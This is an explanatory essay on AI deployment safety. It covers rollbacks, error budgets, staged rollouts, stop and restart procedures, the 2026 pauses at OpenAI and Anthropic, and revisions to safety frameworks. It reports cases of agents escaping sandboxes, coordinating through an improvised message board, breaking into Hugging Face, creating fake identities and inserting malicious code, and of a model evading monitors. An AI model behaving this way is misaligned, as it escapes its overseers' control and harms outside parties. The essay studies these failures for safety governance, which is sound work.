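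A change in data format can also prevent a rollback, because the old version may be unable to read data stored by the new one. Hilton's solution is to first release an intermediate version that can handle the new format but is otherwise identical to the old version. Engineers then change the format, and release the new features only after that. They can undo either release without touching the data. An AI developer would need something similar before changing how a chatbot stores its memories of users.

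Rolling back a model brings some difficulties of its own. The developer has to restore the old weights together with the prompt, filters and tools that staff tested with them. It needs a plan for agents that are halfway through a task, since stopping one while it is moving a company's files could do damage. It also has to know which safety fixes the rollback would remove, and it needs enough computer chips to run the old version for everyone. Having enough chips costs almost nothing extra at the 1% step, because the old version is still serving the other 99%. Once everyone has the new model, keeping that capacity in reserve gets expensive, and the developer will be tempted to use it for something else.

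### Error budgets

Google also has a rule for deciding when a service has failed too often to justify further releases. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes the conflict behind this rule. The company judged product developers largely on how quickly they released features, and reliability engineers on how rarely the service failed. How much risk to take could depend on which side negotiated better.

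An error budget sets in advance when releases must stop. Product managers set a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully over four weeks. The remaining 0.1% is the budget. A monitoring system counts the failures, rather than the developers or the staff responsible for reliability. Developers can keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, releases stop while staff make the service more reliable.

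Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, applies an error budget to a mobile game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target gives it a budget of 1,000 errors. Once the game exceeds that number, the team halts every change except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. An incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority action to address its cause. Disputes go to the chief technology officer. According to the policy, changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so halting them removes the main cause.

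Google Cloud (2018) calls a complete freeze a last resort and suggests alternatives, such as agreeing to spend more time on reliability and less on new features. Google can also slow releases down as the budget runs low. Developers then have their own reason to test carefully, since a bad release could delay their next launch. But this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

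Error budgets suit outages because outages are frequent enough to count, users recover from them, and one failed request is much like another. Google says it counts unplanned downtime because harm to users and lost trust are very hard to measure. In an example Google gives, two faults in a contacts app may produce the same number of errors but need different responses. If the app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers should fix it promptly. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take down the whole service.

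Rare, severe harm would hardly affect an error budget. A target of 99.99% allows 100 failures per million conversations, and the dangerous failure in the rollout example would use 1% of that. At full release, the model could fail dangerously 12,000 times a week while the team stayed within budget.

A separate budget for severe harm would not solve the problem. The company would have to decide in advance how many such harms to accept, and if it accepted one a year, the count would give no warning before that harm happened. Google also lets a team loosen its target if it is struggling to launch features. This is reasonable for a game, but a limit on dangerous answers would be worthless if a company relaxed it whenever the limit blocked a launch.

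A developer could still use error budgets for common, mild faults, such as wrongly refusing harmless requests, and have a separate rule that one confirmed case of severe harm stops the rollout. It could also budget for warning signs, such as blocked attempts by a model to exceed its permissions, which happen more often than actual harm. But a team could then stay within its budget by looking for fewer attempts, so someone outside the team should do the monitoring.

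### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

A rollback works only on copies that the developer controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, keep running them and remove the safeguards with further training. The developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. It could first offer the model on its own servers for a few months, which would reveal some faults. But people who later download the weights can run the model without the filters that protected users during those months.

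Even the first step of a staged rollout puts the developer, and sometimes outsiders, at risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) points out that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm by acting without authorisation, even if nobody is trying to misuse it, both during internal development and after release. The Hugging Face breach was one such case. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Isolation and monitoring therefore have to be in place before staff get the model.

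Some harms are also so serious that even one case is too many. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, restoring the previous version doesn't erase what that person learned. In the rollout example, about 100 failures happened before the alarm even at the smallest step. That might be tolerable if each failure meant a rude answer or a lost file, but not if each could kill thousands of people. For harms like these, the developer has to rely on precautions it takes before the first release, such as testing, withholding an ability, or limiting access.

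### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic limited access in this way in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The company gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at finding security flaws that software makers needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, the partners included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, without also selling the model.

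In this release, Anthropic's partners used the new model to look for faults in their own software, whereas engineers use a canary to look for faults in the new version itself. A low rate of complaints would therefore have been a poor reason to widen access. Better reasons would have been that the partners had repaired most of the faults they found, or that other companies' models were about to reach the same level, so waiting would no longer protect anyone.

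Anthropic said it did not plan to make the Preview generally available but eventually wanted users to have models of that class. By September it offered a newer model in two forms, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on mythos.one with no evident connection to the company. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, declines high-risk requests about hacking and biology or passes them to other Claude models. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted organisations. The temporary restriction has become a lasting division between kinds of customer. This protects the public for longer, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may never pass the vetting.

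OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more conventionally, with separate limits on its most dangerous abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. A small group of testers got access for advanced hacking work first, and this access would later expand through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the release to that of Mythos, since businesses would get a chance to fix vulnerabilities first.

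OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to adjust them later. Starting strict is sensible because the company can see and correct unnecessary interruptions but may never hear about a successful attack. OpenAI also applied stop conditions to individual tasks. Monitoring software halts a task if it detects possibly unauthorised activity, and ChatGPT users may then be asked to review the action before the model continues.

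OpenAI could learn only a limited amount from this rollout, for two reasons. The first organisations got Astra only a few days before millions of subscribers did, which is enough time to catch obvious faults but, as the exposure calculation suggests, rarely enough to catch uncommon ones. Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is better at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so the monitors may have less to catch. But if a model misbehaves and hides it, the people running the rollout may see no reason to stop.

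### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing models early and often and using the problems that emerge to design the next safeguards. It originally argued that real users reveal problems no lab would foresee, and that society adapts better to gradual improvements than to a sudden leap. A staged rollout applies the same idea to a single release.

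In October 2026, David Robinson criticized this approach in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He argued that a company that works by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He concluded that the time for trial and error is over (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*).

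Robinson's argument depends mostly on its second part, because periodic failures might be acceptable as a way to learn if they stayed small. He described the need for stricter methods as new, because current systems are far more capable than those of even six months earlier. He also worried about failures that nobody could learn from afterwards. In a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown.

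Robinson wants AI developers to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. One objection is that those industries learned much of what they know from accidents that killed people, and understand their equipment far better than anyone understands a frontier model. Robinson partly addresses this with his other proposal, that developers should not build much more capable systems until new science can establish whether a model will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

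Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed with Robinson and said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. In posts that thezvi quotes, he said that companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn without it, but that the term also covers their practice of releasing products with known flaws in ways that speed up shipping but not learning.

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success", arguing that if it is now too dangerous to make models much more capable, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage then softened his position. He said he had no regrets if the term only meant getting some real-world experience, but thought it had also given people "license to sloppiness".

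roon's reply is persuasive for some problems. Public use of GPT-4o, for example, exposed sycophancy that OpenAI's tests had missed. It is less persuasive for the dangers that most alarmed people in 2026. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so the company didn't need to release them to discover what they could do. One could reply that OpenAI built those models with experience from earlier releases, but the same experience evidently didn't prepare it to contain them.

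Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, accepted more of the criticism. He agreed that AI developers had adopted too little of the professional safety engineering used in other fields, and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. This implies that the older practices were adequate at the time. thezvi disagrees, and argues that developers should have prepared for more capable models before they existed. thezvi also thinks that even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for systems much more intelligent than people.

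According to Mint, OpenAI responded that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. It also said that it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had recently done both, which counts against the claim that it always puts the next launch first. But a company that works by trial and error, as Robinson describes, could also stop after finding a problem. The statement doesn't address his point about hiring people with experience in other dangerous industries.

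Brundage's distinction would be easier to apply if developers wrote down, for each known flaw, what they expected to learn from release that they couldn't learn from more testing. If they could name nothing, the flaw would be a reason to wait. Astra's reduced monitorability is a hard case. OpenAI knew about it before the launch and disclosed it. Wide use might reveal how often the model conceals its reasoning in ordinary work, but to find out, OpenAI would have to rely on monitors that Astra can sometimes evade.

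## Stopping work and restarting it

A developer can deal with a fault in a released model by restoring the old version. When a model misbehaves in training or in an internal test, there is usually nothing to restore, so the developer has to stop the work and later decide whether to resume it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI had done this several times in 2026 and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

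### What to settle before an emergency

A stop procedure must specify in advance what triggers a stop, who can call one, how much work it covers, who can end it, and what evidence they need to end it. If people have to settle these questions during an incident, they lose time while the model keeps running.

A developer can stop work because of an event, such as a model reaching a network it should not, or because of a finding about what a model can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

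Many people should be able to stop work, but only a few should be able to restart it. A mistaken stop usually wastes a few hours, while a mistaken restart can repeat the original accident. The head of the project should give evidence about whether to restart but should not make the decision alone.

A stop might cover one training run, every job that uses the same model, every job that relies on the same software, or all work on frontier models. If a model escapes through a service that many jobs share, stopping one job leaves the others able to escape the same way. Responders should therefore first stop everything that shares the suspected weakness, which requires knowing what is running, and then restart jobs as they learn more. OpenAI is building tools that let responders halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task.

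The evidence for a restart should include an explanation of what went wrong, a search for other ways it could happen, and a test of whether monitoring would catch a repeat. Staff should write these conditions down early in the stop, before pressure to resume builds.

In its August technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration. Its rules for these decisions were therefore probably not clear enough in July.

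### Automatic triggers, executives and the person on shift

An automatic trigger can act within seconds and is not swayed by launch dates, but it responds only to conditions its designers specified, and the shutdown mechanism can fail. An executive can respond to something nobody foresaw and weigh the consequences for the whole company, but may be asleep, badly informed or reluctant to miss a deadline. Automatic stops therefore suit breaches of a clear boundary, where minutes matter, while executives should decide whether to delay a model by six weeks.

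The person on shift often sees trouble first. Toyota's assembly lines are the best-known example of giving that person the power to stop work. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which calls a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's section, then stops unless the two have solved the problem and the leader has canceled the stop. Workers can therefore ask for help early without stopping the line each time.

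Toyota brought this system to NUMMI, its joint plant with General Motors. John Shook, who helped Toyota train the plant's staff, wrote in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that his General Motors colleagues were surprised that Toyota would trust these workers to stop the line. Toyota also promised each worker that a team leader would come to help within the job cycle, about a minute. In Shook's account, this practical support changed the plant's culture more than any attempt to change attitudes directly.

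An AI developer can copy several parts of this. The first step can be small, such as cutting a model's network access while saving the state of the run. An expert should respond quickly when someone raises an alarm. Managers should thank people for false alarms, because an engineer who has to write a long justification after one mistaken stop will hesitate to stop work again.

Short stops also cost little compared with a serious breach. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A two-hour pause wastes $40,000. If a breach would cost $20 million and a pause would prevent it, pausing for an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.2%. Even if only one alert in 100 were real, 100 pauses would cost $4 million and save $20 million. This calculation leaves out the risk that staff will start to dismiss alerts long before the hundredth.

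The comparison with Toyota has limits because a fault in a model can be harder to see than a missing bolt on a car. An engineer watching a model attempt a hacking test may not be able to tell cheating from success.

### OpenAI's stops in 2026

The table sets out the main stops from July onwards, based on OpenAI's publications and press reports.

| Began | What prompted it | What stopped | What came before the restart | Restarted |
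|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | An outage and a security alert | Tests of hacking ability | Staff blocked the routes they knew about | 7 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert | The hacking test, then all work with the research model behind the breach | No restart of that model announced | – |
| Late July | The Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
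| After the breach | The same breach | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements | 28 August |
| 7 August | The finding about Astra's abilities | Work below the new security standard | A move to secured systems | Job by job |
| 20 September | A monitoring alert | One training run | OpenAI gave up training that model | – |
| By 25 September | The same incident | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Repairs and attempts to break the new defences | 1 October |

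### How staff missed the Hugging Face breach

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May, almost eight weeks before the stop of 19 July, that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been unauthorized internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. Perhaps the behaviour looked like what a hacking test is meant to produce.

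OpenAI briefly stopped the tests after an outage on 4 July and an alert the next day. Staff took the affected service offline, removed exposed credentials and closed the gaps they had found. They resumed the tests on 7 July because the known gaps were closed, but they had not established why the agents kept looking for new ones. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. On 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

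Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to their own models until 20 July, after investigating an alert about unusual account activity.

Stopping everything then took more than a week. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, staff shut down one more checkpoint they had since found.

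The team that saw the first signs, the on-call staff and the response leaders each knew part of what was happening. More expert judgement might not have helped, because the on-call staff used theirs and let the test continue. A simpler rule might have worked better, such as automatically stopping the run after any unexplained internet access until someone outside the project could explain it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped the run in May without anyone needing to foresee an attack on another company.

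### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first paused the use of frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then considered each type of job separately. The initial pause was broader in some ways than the two-week pause that got the most attention, which covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy.

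While the largest planned run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller runs and tests to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. This order lets a company gather evidence before taking the biggest risk. When OpenAI announced that the large run had restarted on 28 August, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Restarting jobs one at a time lets safer work resume sooner, but it requires many separate decisions, each involving a team that wants its own job running again. OpenAI's announcements attribute these decisions to the company without naming the people who made them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approved a restart were also responsible for the delayed research.

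### The September halt

On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began examining the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Yet the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

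Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether staff should stop it. OpenAI's rule from August was to pause after a critical alert unless staff could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied here, the pause came about two hours late. An automatic stop can make people less decisive if they take its failure to trigger as a sign that nothing is wrong. Reviewers need an instruction to check that the run has stopped and to stop it themselves if it hasn't.

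OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but it mattered because the safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them, which cast doubt on the second assumption. Other runs depended on the same defences, so OpenAI had good reason to stop more than this one.

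OpenAI later said the halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count fits the period from 20 September to 1 October. But on 20 September OpenAI stopped only the affected run, and it decided on the wider halt afterwards. If it made that decision on 25 September, as Condon says, the wider halt lasted about six days.

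OpenAI said publicly that it would resume work only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out more attacks on its own defences. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

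This was a much better basis for a restart than the one in July, because OpenAI closed the known way out and also looked for new ones. But the company was still testing its own repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from an earlier pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

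### Anthropic's pauses

In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the report's safeguards. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet.

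Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that over the summer it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A company can pause particular environments while denying that it needs to pause its most capable models altogether, so the word "pause" means little unless the company also says which work has stopped.

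In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He promised to extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

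Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that it then moved more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They are improving the training data and environments and, before major new algorithms are used, assessing whether they will make models harder to monitor. The company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal.

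Postponing a run is easier than interrupting one, because staff have not yet spent weeks on it and nobody has to work out what an escaped model has touched. But a preventive delay has no incident to investigate or broken control to repair, so it is harder to say when the company has done enough. Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but that count does not show how many serious ones remain.

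### What a stop costs

A company that stops work mainly loses time. Anthropic's six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. The revenue a company loses depends on what its rivals release in the meantime and whether customers switch.

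A company that stops alone also does little about the risk from companies that continue. Fudan University published a summary of a report that makes this argument and proposes a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped. This is a strong argument against relying on one company to slow the whole industry, but a much weaker one against stopping a run whose sandbox has just failed, because the danger then comes from the company itself.

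A halt can also harm safety work, because researchers need access to new models to learn how they misbehave. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon. In September, it used AI agents to find the flaws it had to repair before resuming, so its halt could not cover every use of every model. A developer should write such exceptions into the stop order and isolate them more tightly than the work it has stopped. Anthropic's delay avoids much of this problem because its safety staff can keep using existing models while the new one is on hold.

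### Whether the companies stopped too late, or for show

thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, points out that OpenAI trained models for months while they had a shared message board, and detected it only after the attack on Hugging Face. The late-May observation makes this slightly too strong, since one team did notice something. But it also makes OpenAI's record worse, because the company had a warning and did not act on it. OpenAI has accepted that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but a timely alert in June did not lead to a stop, and another in September led to one only after a long delay.

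Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the September escape showed that the August improvements were insufficient. The escape did show that a gap remained, but the improvements may still have helped, since the agent in September sent questions to a chatbot, whereas those in July broke into another company's production systems. The two models had different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

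Whether the pauses are publicity is harder to settle. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when they took opposite positions in August, and a reputation for caution may appeal to investors, customers and staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that he thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate, but that more of its researchers would leave without a pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, 11 days after its stock market debut. The rise may have had other causes, but the delay evidently did not worry investors much.

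Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not pause for publicity. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. It also kept its largest run on hold for longer and later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman answered that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should aim to take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however many weeks that requires.

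Motives matter less if the pause achieves something outsiders can check. Axios saw no assurance that either company would give itself enough time. Freedman said the length and strength of the companies' efforts would depend on market pressures and how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are not enough because one careless developer could endanger the public even if the others behaved well, so he wants legal limits. Lehane, speaking for OpenAI, also called for mandatory national requirements. But in September President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", so for now the companies mostly decide for themselves when to stop.

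They could still make their pauses easier to judge by publishing the scope and the conditions for restarting when each pause begins. OpenAI came close in September, when it named two conditions during the halt and later described the tests it had run. Anthropic has given a minimum length for its delay, but Amodei tied any extension to whether the company is satisfied with its own progress. If Anthropic published a list of the security and alignment tests it intends to pass by January, its embedded evaluators could report whether it had passed them.

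## Revising the safety rules

A published list of restart conditions constrains a company only if the company can't shorten the list when it fails to meet the conditions. The same is true of a whole safety framework. But a framework's writers don't know what the next models will be able to do, so they will get some things wrong and have to change them. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for revision, so how much they constrain developers depends largely on how difficult revision is and who controls it.

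### The commitment problem

Economists have studied this difficulty since Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that announces it will not build flood defences for houses on a flood plain, in order to discourage people from building there. But if people build anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them, and people build because they expect this.

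An AI developer can end up in the same position. In January, it announces that it will not release a model that can help novices make biological weapons until its filters block 99% of attempts to get such help. By October it has such a model, but the filters block only 95%. Reaching 99% would take three months and cost $300 million in lost sales, and a rival is about to release something similar. The leaders argue, perhaps correctly, that 99% was always a guess. They change the figure to 95% and release the model.

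The harm starts well before October, because staff who expect the leaders to give way have less reason to work on the filters. If $20 million of extra work early in the year would get the filters to 99% in time, it is worth paying for as long as the chance that the leaders will keep the rule is above about 7% (20 divided by 300). So a rule can be useful even if the leaders might break it. But if nobody knows how to reach 99%, even a completely firm rule won't produce better filters, and the company's only choices in October are to stop or to change the rule.

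Rules that nobody can change also cause problems. For example, the 99% test might count ordinary chemistry questions as attacks, so meeting it would block students without protecting anyone. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise for central banks. The government can overrule the bank but faces a penalty for doing so, so it does this only in extreme circumstances. For an AI developer, the penalty could be a delay, bad publicity or the need to persuade an outsider. When judging a rule change, it also helps to ask whether the company would have made it if its newest model were nowhere near the threshold.

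### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined the levels up to ASL-3, and Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. This was a sensible answer to the commitment problem, because a company that writes its next rules early doesn't yet know how burdensome they will be.

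Some of Anthropic's later changes to its safety policy corrected early guesses. The first version required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and operate independently. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this level did not justify the stronger safeguards and made it a reason for further tests instead. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

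At the same time, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Rushed testing is a real problem, but outsiders have reason to wonder whether Anthropic would have found the deadline too short if it had met it.

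On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise to define the next level. It explained that dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal model weights. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

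Anthropic's argument for the May change was that large numbers of people were more likely to get unrestricted help through a jailbreak, a way of talking a model past its safeguards, than through stolen weights. That may well be right. But Anthropic relaxed the standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the earlier version.

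Obsolete found that the main list of policy versions did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, since the board has to approve every revision. Anthropic later added that its policy did specify which abilities would call for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered the tests that would warn when a model was getting close to those abilities, and the company had not published those tests. Obsolete accepted that frameworks need updating but wanted companies to distinguish clarifications from broken commitments.

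### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

In 2024, Anthropic described its policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says in the current version that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

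Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise requires it to wait when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to hurry. It can still choose to pause, as it did in November.

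Anthropic's stated reason is that the risk to the public depends on what every developer does, and that if the careful ones stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise this kind of policy in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has given further reasons in a personal capacity. Under the old policy, the next level would probably have required Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in the time available without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. The goal was too far out of reach to give staff much to work towards. By contrast, he considers Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks seeking help with biological weapons a difficult but achievable goal, and thinks the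 company would not have built such strong defences without the policy.

Karnofsky also thought that the pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If staff concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, the company would have to pause or slow down, so they were under enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He didn't think they made unreasonable decisions. He also doubted that a pause by one company would alarm anyone else, because a developer that can't show its model is safe may also be unable to convince others that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large controlled trial.

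His point about distorted judgement applies to any threshold with serious consequences. But a company can reduce the pressure and keep the consequences by letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 goes only part of the way, because it requires Anthropic to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

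*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Several developers could adopt the same condition and each cite the others as its reason to continue, even if all of them would rather stop together. Karnofsky disagrees. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever Anthropic's policy was. If so, the old pledge did little to restrain them.

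Anthropic replaced the pledge with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, but the archive makes it much harder for the company to lower a target unnoticed.

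### Crossing a threshold in November 2026

One threshold in Anthropic's new policy concerns AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic can reach it if AI progress doubles in speed, or if the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. Since July, steady or slowing progress does not cross the threshold, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. The company wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may continue without speeding up.

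*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR had earlier calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

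At 1.97, a small change in wording could decide the result, and the July revision took effect only a week before the date METR considered. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later. The February change mattered more. Karnofsky says that crossing the top research threshold under the old policy would have forced a pause or slowdown. The new policy requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings.

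Karnofsky had predicted that a company would find it easier to be honest about risk if honesty had milder consequences. The November declaration fits both his prediction and the critics' worry, since the company passed its most serious threshold without having to stop. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who follow the policy but not stock market filings could easily have missed the declaration.

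### OpenAI's adjustment clause

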